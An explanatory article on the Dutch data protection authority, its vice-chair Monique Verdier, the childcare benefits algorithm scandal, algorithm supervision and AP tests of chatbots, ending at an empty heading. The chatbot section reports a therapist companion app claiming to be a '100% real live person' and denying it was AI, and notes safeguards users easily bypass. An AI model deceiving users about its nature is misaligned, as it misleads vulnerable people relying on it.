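# Monique Verdier and the supervision of algorithms and AI in the Netherlands

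## From the childcare benefits scandal to a national coordinator for algorithms, 2019 to 2023

Monique Verdier has been vice-chair of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the independent Dutch data protection authority, since 1 January 2019. The AP checks whether companies, public bodies and associations handle personal data lawfully, and can fine those that do not. Since January 2023 it has also coordinated the supervision of algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) in the Netherlands. This task grew out of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and used a self-learning algorithm to help choose whom to check.

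### Verdier and the board of the AP

Verdier came to the AP from healthcare. She spent years on the executive boards of two hospitals, the Groene Hart in Gouda and the Albert Schweitzer in Dordrecht, and also worked as an adviser and supervisor in the sector, according to her speaker biography for ECP's *Nationale Privacy Conferentie 2022*.

The AP's chair serves a five-year term, which the government can renew once, as Computable reported in *AP-voorzitter Wolfsen krijgt nieuw mandaat* (2021) when the cabinet agreed to reappoint Aleid Wolfsen. If the same rule applies to the other members, Verdier's first term ended at the end of 2023 and a second would run to the end of 2028. She was still deputy chair in May 2026, when she commented in DutchNews.nl's *Big tech lawyer to chair Dutch privacy watchdog AP* on the choice of Geert Potjewijd to succeed Wolfsen.

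The AP's board has three members. Under the rules that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) adopted in September 2025, they meet in private, in principle once a week, and try to agree unanimously. If they cannot, they normally wait a week and then vote by majority. But the board may not decide on a theme without the consent of the member who holds that portfolio. The chair leads the organisation and appoints another member as vice-chair, who takes over the chair's powers when the chair is absent. In 2022 the board consisted of Wolfsen, Verdier and Katja Mur. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' annual report, *Jaarverslag 2022*, all three took part in every branch of the work, from enforcement and complaints to advice on bills.

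Verdier's role as stand-in for the chair has mattered more since the summer of 2026. Until May 2027, Potjewijd may not take part in discussions about several big technology companies that he or his former law firm represented, according to Drimble's *Voorzitter Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens moet afzijdig blijven over ex-klanten* (2026), a summary of a report by the news site Netkwesties. That leaves two members to discuss those companies. Under the board rules, the chair has the casting vote when two members tie, and a vice-chair who replaces the chair inherits it. On this reading, Verdier could settle such a tie herself, unless the other member holds the portfolio concerned.

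The AP became a separate legal entity on the day Verdier started. Its staff had grown from 109 to 157 full-time posts during 2018, according to a paper of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The state contributed €29.0 million to its budget in 2022. Monterie (2026) reported in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* that the AP will have €56.8 million for 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026.

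### The GDPR, Article 22 and the AI Act

Most of the AP's powers come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. An organisation needs a legal ground for every use of personal data. A public body can usually rely on its public task, but only for data it needs for that task. Data meets this test only if the harm to people is in proportion to the aim and the body has no less intrusive way of reaching it. The use must also be fair, which rules out discrimination.

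Article 22 of the GDPR protects people against fully automated decisions, including those based on profiling, that change their legal position or affect them about as seriously. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases that a law allows with safeguards. An organisation can also stay outside Article 22 by having a person meaningfully review the outcome, which requires the authority, information and time to change the decision.

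The hard cases arise earlier in the process. Many organisations use algorithms for risk selection, to choose which people or files staff will check, for instance for fraud. Such an algorithm does not itself refuse anyone anything, but it can determine who comes under suspicion.

EU negotiators had not yet agreed on the text of the AI Act when the AP took up its coordinating task. The Act adapts product safety law to AI. It bans some uses and sets requirements for others according to their risk. Stefan Kulk of the AP pointed out in a 2023 presentation, *Supervision of algorithms and AI*, that the Act extends the idea of risk from safety to fundamental rights.

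### How the tax administration selected parents

Childcare benefit is a state contribution to the cost of formal childcare, and about 583,000 households received it when the AP investigated. Toeslagen, the benefits department of the tax administration, pays in advance and checks afterwards, so parents may have spent the money long before an official decides they were not entitled to it.

The benefits system rests on trust and is open to abuse, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) explained in its July 2020 investigation report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. From 2011, political choices pushed Toeslagen towards fighting fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. In 2013 the tax administration set up a special team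 against organised abuse.

The department handled nationality data in several ways, the simplest of which was storing it. Until January 2014, the population register recorded Dutch citizens' second nationalities and passed them to the tax administration. The register then stopped doing so for new entries, but the old data stayed in the benefits system. In May 2018 that system still held a second nationality for over 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). Toeslagen finished deleting the data on 30 June 2020.

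The algorithm also used nationality. From 2013 Toeslagen ran a self-learning risk classification model that weighed dozens of indicators, such as the number of children, to estimate how likely an application was to contain an error. At least from March 2016 until October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. In combination with other indicators, a foreign nationality raised the chance that the model would select an application for an employee to assess by hand. The minister of Finance gave this account to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), which set it out in its decision to impose a fine, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

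Toeslagen had added the nationality indicator because of what its staff found in earlier checks. Those findings were weak evidence, since officials find more errors where they check more closely. The minister later conceded that the indicator had no proper, objective basis.

Staff also searched directly by nationality. When they investigated organised fraud, they generally looked up the nationality of the applicants involved, including any second nationality. Toeslagen formally ended searches by nationality in June 2019.

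Accounts of the scandal often conflate these practices. The law firm Clifford Chance, for example, wrote in *Dutch government fraud scandal leads to record breaking GDPR fine* (2022) that the algorithm led to ethnic profiling of applicants with dual nationality. But the model counted anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, including a parent who also had a Moroccan passport. A second nationality mattered in the fraud investigations and in the stored records. Case handlers could see it on their screens, but the AP did not establish that they used it for selection, as the government stressed when answering questions from the Tweede Kamer.

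### What happened to the families

The tax administration wrongly labelled some of the parents it selected for checks as fraudsters and made them repay benefits, sometimes thousands of euros. The National Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that Toeslagen had been disproportionately harsh. A government advisory committee found that the department had deliberately sought out the limits of enforcement and crossed them.

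In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, one speaker recalled a woman whom the government had hounded as a fraudster. She lost her job and her relationship and became depressed, and the speaker said the same had happened to many others. The cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021.

In *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), Amnesty International, which wrote a report on the model, called the algorithm a small but important and neglected part of the scandal. That seems right. The model helped decide, in a discriminatory way, who came under scrutiny, but the demands for repayment came from officials and the policy they carried out.

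### The AP's investigation and the fines

The AP's investigation began in April 2017, when someone told the AP that Toeslagen kept the second nationalities of Dutch applicants in Excel files and probably checked people with a foreign nationality more often. A similar tip followed in July. The AP asked the tax administration about this, and it replied that same month that it held no such data and did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks.

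The director of Toeslagen admitted almost two years later, in April 2019, that this reply had been partly wrong and partly incomplete. By then, Verdier had been on the board for a few months. The AP's investigators visited Toeslagen in Utrecht on 25 April 2019, where they demanded documents, questioned staff and examined the computer systems. They made a second visit in January 2020, in The Hague. When Wolfsen presented the results, he complained that the tax administration had misled the AP several times and had not always told the truth straight away, as Nextens reported in *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

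The AP concluded that Toeslagen had broken the law by storing second nationalities, using nationality as an indicator in its risk model and using it in fraud searches. The department had needed none of this for its task. The AP also judged the indicator and the searches discriminatory, because they treated people differently by nationality without an objective justification.

The investigators had also planned to examine Article 22, but the AP based the fine on the rules about lawfulness and fairness, and its conclusions do not include a breach of Article 22. The AP could therefore punish a discriminatory selection without settling whether a selection is itself an automated decision. That question came up again in later cases of government risk selection.

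The minister of Finance, who was legally responsible for Toeslagen, accepted the findings in September 2020. On 25 November 2021 the AP imposed fines totalling €2.75 million. Under its own policy, the AP normally limits a fine to €1 million per breach, but it set that policy aside because the violations were so serious, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*.

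A larger fine followed on 12 April 2022 for a different system, the tax administration's blacklist of suspected fraudsters, known as the FSV. The blacklist broke privacy law in six ways, as DutchNews.nl reported in *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). It held 270,000 people. Wolfsen said that for more than six years the tax administration had often wrongly labelled people as fraudsters, "with dire consequences", in Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

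The tax administration did not tell people they were on the list. It typically refused them the payment arrangements that other taxpayers in debt could get, according to Techzine's *AP fines Dutch tax administration for ‘unprecedented’ GDPR violation*. It switched the system off in February 2020, before the fine.

The tax administration still did not comply with privacy rules after the two fines. In November 2026 the AP found that the administration failed ten out of twelve privacy checks and did too little to prevent discrimination in automated selection, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026).

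Wolfsen, as chair, spoke for the AP about the investigation and both fines. Verdier signed a more general statement, the foreword to the annual report for 2022, with Wolfsen and Mur. They wrote that they would rather step in before things go wrong, and one of their examples was a person who suffers from an algorithm "built on prejudice".

### The coordinating task of January 2023

Computable noted that the scandal made plans for an algorithm supervisor more urgent. The next coalition agreement promised checks on algorithms for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness, and placed the new supervisor inside the AP. The government sent parliament a design in December 2022. In January 2023 the AP started its Department for the Coordination of Algorithmic Oversight (DCA).

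The AP received €0.35 million in 2022 to prepare for the new task, little more than one percent of its state funding that year. It also receives €2.61 million a year to strengthen its supervision of algorithms that use personal data, which is part of its ordinary work under the GDPR. Some of that money pays for investigations and new staff. The DCA also covers algorithms that process no personal data, because these can harm people too.

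The department has three jobs. It collects and analyses signs of cross-sector risks and shares them with ministries and other supervisors. It helps those supervisors work together and identifies remaining gaps in supervision. It also works with them on joint guidance, so that companies and municipalities do not get conflicting explanations of, say, transparency from different authorities.

Members of parliament wanted to know how far the AP's authority went and whether it could overrule other supervisors. State secretary A.C. van Huffelen answered in a letter to parliament of 24 May 2023 that it could not (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2023). Each supervisor decides for itself how to use its powers, and none has a deciding vote on algorithms. The AP can fine an organisation for breaking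 data protection law, but the central bank and the financial markets authority decide how to apply the rules of their own sector.

Van Huffelen gave the example of a hospital that uses an AI system to process patients' data. Both the AP and the health inspectorate may be able to act, and they have to agree who does what. A member asked whether the AP knew enough to test everything. Van Huffelen replied that the AP supervises only compliance with data protection law, and that it has enough expertise for that.

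The other supervisors had reasons to protect their own roles. Van Huffelen had met seven supervisors, including the AP, on 27 March 2023, and they broadly agreed that they needed to coordinate. But the financial supervisors and the digital infrastructure inspectorate (RDI) pointed out that they already had long experience with algorithms, and some warned against having too many consultative bodies. A working group on AI already brought together more than twenty inspectorates and other authorities. In that year's presentation, Kulk described supervisors as used to thinking "inside their own box".

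This design addresses only part of the problem that the benefits scandal exposed. A department that gathers signals from many sectors might have connected the 2017 tips with the Ombudsman's findings from that year, but it could not have forced the tax administration to correct its false reply. The AP got the facts by using its powers under data protection law to demand documents and inspect systems. When an algorithm uses no personal data, the DCA has to persuade another supervisor with comparable powers to use them, if there is one.

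Rahimi, a member of parliament for the liberal party VVD, proposed that an auditor examine algorithms every year, much as an accountant examines a municipality's books. Van Huffelen did not commit to this, but pointed to a plan to explore periodic audits of the government's own algorithms. The state's audit service might carry them out, and the main findings would go to the AP and other supervisors.

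## The half-yearly risk reports and automated decisions about citizens, 2023 to 2026

The DCA's most visible product is a report on the risks of algorithms and AI in the Netherlands, which it publishes roughly every six months. The AP uses these reports to warn ministers, parliament, companies and the public while they can still act. The recommendations are not binding, although some concern laws that the AP enforces.

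### How the AP makes the risk reports

The AP published the first edition, *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2023), under its English name, the Dutch Data Protection Authority. The edition was partly a trial of the method. In it, the DCA aimed to describe current risks from available information, without making predictions. The report covered algorithms that affect people, from those that apply a single fixed rule to self-learning systems.

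For the second edition of the *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands*, which covers the winter of 2023/2024, the DCA drew on its own observations, analyses by other bodies and conversations with more than 100 Dutch and international organisations. It also surveyed 24 Dutch supervisors. More than 40 percent of them had investigated algorithms or AI in 2023, but only a few received complaints from the public. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) acknowledged in the report that its picture was incomplete and might contain errors. Because the method depends on what others notice and pass on, the DCA is unlikely to hear of harm that nobody recognises as caused by an algorithm.

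### The message of each edition

In July 2023 the AP concluded that the Netherlands had to do more to control algorithms, and it urged the outgoing cabinet not to wait for its successor. It advised organisations to be cautious if they doubted their own controls. It also complained that important institutions treated their algorithms as an internal matter. The police, for example, had published little technical information about their Crime Anticipation System.

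Half a year later the AP cautiously estimated that the risks had grown, mainly because organisations were adopting generative AI faster than they were learning to control it. It called for a national master plan with goals for 2030, modelled on the Delta Plan, the programme of dams and flood barriers that followed the floods of 1953. The plan had five parts: human control, secure systems, organisations in control of their algorithms, a national base of knowledge and infrastructure, and international standards. The AP also proposed indicators to measure yearly progress. One was a fall in the number of reported incidents, which is a poor measure when few people report them, because better reporting would raise the number.

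The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) published the third edition of its *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* in the summer of 2024. Its main message was that risk management still lagged behind the technology. The report paid special attention to local government, which uses most of the public sector's AI systems. Municipalities had a limited overview of their own systems, councillors doubted whether they knew enough about AI, and few local audit offices had looked into it. The AP asked the new cabinet to revise the 2019 national AI strategy and no longer pressed for a Delta Plan.

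Edition 4, of 12 February 2025, was milder. According to its summary, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *In het kort* (2025), the Netherlands was moving in the right direction with its frameworks for responsible use, but public bodies registered too few of their algorithms, so nobody had an adequate view of risky systems and incidents. The edition also included tests of companion and therapy chatbots.

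State secretary E. van Marum replied to edition 4 for the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, the interior ministry, on 21 August 2025, five weeks after the next edition had come out. Van Marum called the risk reports a good gauge and agreed with most of edition 4. On chatbots, Van Marum pointed to the transparency rules in the AI Act, but acknowledged that no research was under way specifically into their use for therapy, although the AP had asked for it.

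The fifth edition appeared on 15 July 2025, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. It covered emotion recognition, among other subjects, and confirmed the plan to open a test environment in August 2026 where developers could get help with the AI Act.

The sixth edition of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' report, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, is dated February 2026 and came out on 5 March. Its title no longer included the word "risks". The special subject was recruitment. The AP found that organisations were making uneven progress with responsible AI, and that rapid adoption left too little room for controls to develop. It asked the new cabinet to speed up and fund AI supervision. A seventh edition would have been due in the second half of 2026, but it is unclear whether one appeared.

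### Nine ratings of Dutch control over AI

In edition 4 the AP rated nine "pillars" of Dutch control over algorithms and AI, and it has repeated the rating since. The scale runs from "on course" through "needs attention" and "needs heightened attention" to "insufficient progress".

| Pillar | February 2025 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025/2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip on the development of the technology | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |
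| Understanding and control of new risks | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |
| National AI ecosystem | Attention | Attention | On course |
| Public trust, awareness and knowledge | On course | On course | On course |
| Rules and powers for supervision | On course | Attention | Insufficient progress |
| Usable, harmonised standards | Insufficient progress | Heightened attention | Insufficient progress |
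| Registration and transparency | Heightened attention | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| View of incidents and learning from them | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Governance, risk management and audits | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |

Two pillars had the lowest rating in summer 2025, and four had it the following winter. The rating for supervisory powers fell fastest, dropping from the top of the scale to the bottom in a year and skipping a step. The AP explained that the rules and powers it needed to supervise AI had still not arrived, and that proposals to change the AI Act added uncertainty. Standards also did badly. Of the about ten that the AI Act requires, only the one on quality management was far enough along for consultation in autumn 2026.

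Only the national ecosystem improved, thanks to investment and plans for a Dutch "AI factory".

The AP explains each rating in a sentence or two and publishes no threshold for moving a pillar up or down. It judges the pillars against demands that rise every year, so a pillar can improve without its rating changing. Some ratings are hard to follow. The AP rates public trust, awareness and knowledge "on course", yet it calls trust fragile. In edition 3 it cited an Ipsos survey in which 36 percent of Dutch people saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, down from 43 percent a year earlier. The Netherlands came last of 32 countries.

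The AP is also not a neutral judge here, because it would gain tasks and money from the law whose absence lowered the supervision rating. In the same edition, it complained that nobody had yet arranged its funding to prepare for those tasks in 2026. The rating may still be right, since the Netherlands had missed the August 2025 deadline for designating supervisors, but whether that deserves "heightened attention" or "insufficient progress" is a matter of judgement.

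### The algorithm register

The evidence for the registration rating is stronger. Public bodies can describe their algorithms in a national register, where citizens, journalists and politicians can look them up. In November 2023 the register held about 190 algorithms, many from the four largest cities. The government promised mandatory registration in 2022, and the AP has called for it since its first risk report.

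In the August 2025 reply, State Secretary Van Marum wrote that central government bodies had agreed to register all their high-risk AI systems by the end of that year. He was still exploring whether mandatory registration was desirable.

Registration went slowly, according to the figures in edition 6. Ministries had identified 370 algorithms in an inventory for the AI Act, but they and their agencies had only 199 in the register in July 2025 and 232 in November. The inventory and the register may not cover exactly the same systems, so the gap is only a rough measure. Many municipalities had registered nothing.

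The kinds of algorithms that organisations register matter as much as the number. Nearly 20 percent of the entries they added or changed between June and December 2025 concerned secure email or anonymising documents, while only 15 percent concerned municipalities' core work in welfare and care. But the police had registered the Crime Anticipation System, and the child protection board had added a system that predicts whether young sex offenders will reoffend. The AP praised these entries because such systems can deeply affect people's lives.

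### DUO and the case for random samples

At the end of June 2023 the education minister stopped a fraud detection algorithm at DUO, the agency that pays student grants. DUO had used it to select students for checks on the housing grant. Journalists had reported that it might discriminate, and a later investigation concluded that it did. The government and DUO apologised. The AP noted in July 2023 that, even after the benefits scandal, the government could not yet rely on its own controls to catch such problems.

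In edition 3 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens described how a risk-selection algorithm can confirm its own mistakes. Suppose an agency has 10,000 applicants, 2,000 in group A and 8,000 in group B, and 5 percent of each group commits fraud. The agency can check 1,000 people, and because of skewed old data its algorithm picks 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Inspectors then find 40 fraudsters in group A and 10 in group B.

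If the agency retrains the algorithm on these results and treats everyone it did not check as honest, the fraud rate seems to be 2 percent in group A and about 0.1 percent in group B. Next time the algorithm will pick even more people from group A, although the two groups behave identically. Dividing the fraud cases by the number of checks would reveal the error here, but the bias is harder to see in real models because they combine many characteristics.

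The agency can compare the algorithm's selections with a random sample. If it checked 1,000 people at random, it would find about 10 fraudsters in group A and 40 in group B. Group A would account for 20 percent of the fraud but 80 percent of the algorithm's selections. In a similar example that the AP used, people of one nationality accounted for 95 percent of the claims selected by a travel insurer's algorithm, but only 15 percent of the fraud in the random sample.

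The AP therefore recommended that organisations send some files to inspectors at random. If inspectors do not know which files were chosen at random, they cannot assume there is good reason to suspect every file they receive. The random sample can also reveal new types of fraud that the algorithm was not trained to detect.

Random checks have drawbacks. The sample has to be large enough to compare groups, and with a fraud rate of 5 percent, 100 checks would yield only about five cases. People without any sign of fraud have to undergo a check, which may be acceptable for paperwork but much less so for a home visit. An agency that wants to test for ethnic discrimination also needs data on ethnicity, which the GDPR forbids it to process unless an exception applies. And a good sample does not make an algorithm lawful if the algorithm uses an indicator that it should not use at all.

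### Is a selection already a decision?

The 2021 fine had not settled whether selecting someone for a check can itself be an automated decision under Article 22. Dutch law makes an exception for some fully automated decisions, but not for those based on profiling, so public bodies would need a specific law for selection by profile if it counted as such a decision.

Doubts grew after March 2023, when an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice argued that a score from the German credit agency SCHUFA could itself be an automated decision. The finance ministry asked the state advocate, the government's lawyer, for an opinion. According to *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025), the state advocate thought risk selection could probably fall under Article 22. The ministry then turned to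 the AP.

The AP gave a more permissive answer on 10 October 2024. Risk selection is not an automated decision if it only determines which files an employee will handle, and if any consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. In that case no specific law is necessary. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026) lists the five conditions that the AP attached:

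- The organisation investigates the risk of discrimination beforehand and deals with it.
- It tests periodically for discrimination afterwards.
- Legal consequences take effect only after meaningful human intervention.
- The selection has no other significant effects on the person.
- If a decision follows, the person can know that the selection took place.

The cabinet replied in December 2024 that public bodies already met these conditions to varying degrees, but had to improve. In 2025 the government told the Tweede Kamer that the norms for automated risk selection were not yet settled. A year later the interior ministry reported that organisations struggled to tell ordinary selection from selection by profile and did not know what counted as another "significant effect". The ministry also wanted to examine whether a specific law might protect citizens better, even if the GDPR does not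 require one.

The evidence about practice is thin. Drouen and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 86 public service providers and received 36 complete answers. They also interviewed staff at eleven organisations, but did not examine the algorithms themselves. Most organisations had not explicitly considered discrimination when they developed their tools. All eleven carried out some kind of periodic check, though some checks covered only whether the tool worked technically. Many interviewees said that a risk score did not change how an employee assessed a file, but an employee who trusts the computer too much would be likely to say the same.

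On this basis the ministry wrote in June 2026 that meaningful human intervention always took place between a selection and a decision, but it warned against generalising from the study. The AP's 2025 examination of the tax administration supports that caution. The tax administration uses more than a hundred selection models, and the AP found that for some of them it was not known whether a person intervened at all. Many selection criteria rested on general experience or had no written justification, and only a small share of the models had undergone a privacy assessment.

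In a letter signed by board member Katja Mur on 8 August 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) asked the tax administration for a plan to fix this. The request covered the first four conditions from the 2024 advice, but not the one about informing people. None of the organisations in the study by Drouen and colleagues mentioned risk selection in their decisions either, although some were working on it.

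The ministry has promised more research, including on the use of sensitive data to test for discrimination, and is helping to develop a technical standard for such tests. It was also considering a change to general administrative law. The civil society groups Bits of Freedom and Amnesty International told Potjewijd in their *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026) that they hoped for more enforcement by the AP, and complained that the government regularly uses experimental profiling algorithms.

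### Human review and people's knowledge of their rights

The AP's advice depends heavily on the employee who reviews a selection. In edition 2 it had warned that employees who work under pressure and lack expertise can become a "human stamping machine". They need to be able to reach their own judgement and do the work without the algorithm.

The AP turned this into guidance in July 2025, after a public consultation. The guidance offers examples and questions about staff, technology, procedures and governance (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Better decision-making with AI*, 2025). For instance, an organisation might ask whether reviewers have enough time and whether the system clearly shows them what they need to see. The guidance does not explain when an outcome is a "decision", or when it affects someone "significantly". The AP planned to work on the meaning of "significantly" that year, but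 public bodies were still asking about it in June 2026.

A right to human intervention also helps little if people do not know about it. In April 2025 the research firm Invior surveyed 1,480 members of its citizens' panel for the AP, which published the results a year later. PPC Land reported that 37 percent did not know they had this right, while 89 percent knew they could ask what an organisation does with their data. Another 37 percent believed they had a right not to be treated by a computer, which Invior had made up.

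People also have trouble recognising an algorithm at work. One question described someone who had been waiting for social housing for years without being invited to a viewing. The AP knew of a real case in which software had miscalculated a man's income and excluded him. Only 36 percent of respondents thought an algorithm was a likely cause, while 87 percent suspected one behind targeted advertising.

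Nineteen percent of respondents said that an organisation had once made an unfavourable decision about them that it could not explain, though some of those decisions may have had nothing to do with algorithms. Of those who reported such a decision, 39 percent had not complained to anyone and only 5 percent, about 14 people, had gone to the AP, which helps explain why the DCA hears so little about incidents. Only 15 percent of the people Invior approached took part, all of them members of an online panel, so people with few digital skills are probably underrepresented.

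### The warning about debt collectors

In October 2026 the AP warned that the use of algorithms and AI by debt collection agencies could lead to wrong decisions, discrimination and unequal treatment. It had looked at a sample of agencies and found that they increasingly use these technologies, according to Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026). Agencies use AI to estimate the chance of recovering a debt and to search registers and the internet for information about debtors, such as bank details or social media activity.

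The cabinet had already acknowledged some of these risks in 2024, in answers to the Tweede Kamer after Bits of Freedom raised the issue, and had left it to the supervisor to check compliance. Mur, who spoke for the AP in 2026, pointed out that AI can make mistakes and that debt collection can have serious consequences for people. The AP wants every important decision to involve an employee who can account for the outcome. But an estimate of whether someone will pay comes before any such decision. If an agency pursues some debtors harder because of their scores, it has to work out whether that already affects them "significantly", a term the AP's guidance did not explain.

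## Warnings about chatbots as companions, therapists and voting advisers, 2025 to 2026

In its warnings about chatbots, the AP has addressed users and app makers directly, because users install chatbots and start the conversations themselves, sometimes about matters they would otherwise take to a friend or a therapist. Tax offices and debt collectors, by contrast, decide which algorithms they use on people.

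### Nine apps for friendship and therapy

For the fourth edition of its risk report, in February 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) tested nine chatbot apps for virtual friendship or mental health. Companion apps imitate a close relationship with the user, and mental health apps claim to make people feel better. According to market figures the AP cited, people downloaded chatbot apps of all kinds 630 million times worldwide between January and August 2024.

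The testers checked whether the apps were open and consistent about being AI, how they responded to mental health problems and what they did in a crisis. In October 2024 a tester asked the therapist character in a companion app whether it was a person. It replied that it was a "100% real live person" and asked why the tester would doubt it. It also denied being an AI chatbot when the tester asked.

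For the crisis test, the testers hinted at an emergency in words, hinted at an action or stated the emergency outright. The apps hardly ever pointed the user to an official source of help.

The test does not show how often these apps fail, because it covered only nine of them and a chatbot may answer the same message differently the next day. Even one bad answer could matter, though, since a person in crisis may ask only once. The AP concluded that such apps were generally not transparent or reliable enough and were risky in a crisis. It also criticised their design, which can make users forget they are talking to a machine and come to depend on it. The AP's summary of the edition quotes no board member, so these are the organisation's findings rather than Verdier's in particular.

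The AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since that same month. The transparency rules that the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties pointed to in its reply would help against a chatbot that poses as a human therapist, but would not require it to refer anyone to a helpline.

### Children and the makers' safeguards

A year later, in edition 6, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that children and teenagers still had too little protection. It relied mainly on other people's research. In a British study, 64 percent of children and 71 percent of vulnerable children used AI chatbots. Of the vulnerable children, a quarter would rather talk to a chatbot than to a person, and 23 percent used one because they had nobody else to talk to. The most recent Dutch figure in the report was lower, at 34 percent of 12- to 18-year-olds, but it dated from 2024.

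The AP gave two reasons why children run a greater risk than adults. First, they find it harder to judge what a chatbot tells them, and in one group of 8- to 13-year-olds, 31 percent said they always believed it. Second, they are more sensitive to rewards, which companion apps give for frequent use, for example by unlocking video calls or more intimate conversations. The longer a child uses such an app, the more personal and sympathetic its tone becomes.

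OpenAI had adjusted ChatGPT after criticism of its use for therapy. Anthropic's chatbot Claude could now end a conversation, for instance when a user asked for harmful content. Meta had announced measures to make conversations with children safer. The AP doubted that these measures were enough. Users could often get round the safeguards easily, Meta's internal chatbot policy had allowed harmful conversations, and some makers were adding new features such as explicit content.

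The AP also pointed to reports of psychosis linked to chatbots and to a lawsuit by American parents against OpenAI after their teenage son's suicide. Such cases show that serious harm is possible, but not how common it is or whether the chatbot caused it. The AP expected the true number of incidents to be higher than reported, because many go unseen.

Government policy lagged behind. The health ministry advised parents to keep children off social media until age 15, but this advice did not cover chatbots, and the government did not favour a legal age limit. New school targets for digital skills will apply from 2027, with a transition period until 2031.

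### The voting test of October 2025

On 21 October 2025, eight days before the parliamentary election, the AP warned voters not to ask chatbots whom to vote for. It had tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral.

The AP built profiles of invented voters from the statements in StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two online voting aids that compare users' opinions on about 30 political statements with the parties' positions. Each profile matched the positions of one party. The AP asked the chatbots for the three parties that suited each voter best, then checked whether the advice fitted the party the profile was based on.

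*Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (Al Jazeera, 2025) put the number of these voters at 1,500. But *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025), a Euronews article, gave a figure of 200 profiles for each party. *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (Reuters, 2025) noted that 15 parties held seats, which would make 3,000 profiles. The numbers would agree if the AP made 100 profiles per party from each voting aid, though neither Al Jazeera nor Euronews mentions this.

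A chatbot that recognised every profile would therefore have put any two parties first in 2 out of 15 cases, or about 13 percent. In over 56 percent of cases, the four chatbots chose either the PVV, the anti-immigration party of Geert Wilders, or GroenLinks-PvdA, the alliance of greens and social democrats. The PVV came first in 30 percent and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25 percent, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). For one chatbot, the two parties' combined share was over 80 percent. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens did not name that chatbot in its press release *AP warns* (2025).

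These figures imply a high error rate. Even if the chatbots got every PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA profile right, those profiles would account for only 13 of the 56 percentage points. The other 43 points must come from profiles modelled on the remaining thirteen parties, which made up 87 percent of the total. The chatbots therefore recommended one of the two big parties for at least 49 percent of those profiles, and the most extreme chatbot did so for at least three quarters of them.

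The liberal parties D66 and VVD, the Socialist Party and the animal rights party came first much less often. The Christian democratic CDA, the farmers' party BBB, the orthodox Protestant SGP and DENK almost never did, even when a profile matched their views exactly.

An even spread across parties is a good way to test whether a chatbot can tell them apart, but it does not resemble the electorate. Forecasters expected the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA to win the most seats, so advice to choose one of them would be right more often among real voters than in the test.

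### Why the chatbots kept choosing the same parties

The AP called the pattern a "vacuum cleaner effect". The chatbots matched most progressive profiles on the left with GroenLinks-PvdA and most conservative ones on the right with the PVV, and they almost never recommended parties in the centre. The AP stressed that nobody had biased the chatbots on purpose, as The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) reported. It said the bias arose because their makers did not design them as voting aids, and because they draw on training data that outsiders cannot verify and on internet pages that may be wrong or out of date.

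Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project at the AP, told Euronews that a language model is a statistical machine for predicting words. If a voter's views lean to one side, the model picks a party that seems a safe choice for that side, and it can miss the differences between parties that agree on most issues. Communication scientist Gabi Schaap put more weight on publicity in Radboud University's *Why you should (not) let AI decide who you vote for*, saying that chatbots name the parties that people talk about most.

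Publicity cannot be the whole explanation. The CDA almost never came first, although it was catching up with the PVV in the polls that month. Old training data might explain that, but it should also have hurt JA21, a young right-wing party with relatively little media coverage, which the chatbots recommended surprisingly often. The AP says outsiders cannot find out why a chatbot gives a particular answer, so its explanation is a plausible guess that the AP did not test.

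### Verdier's case against chatbot advice

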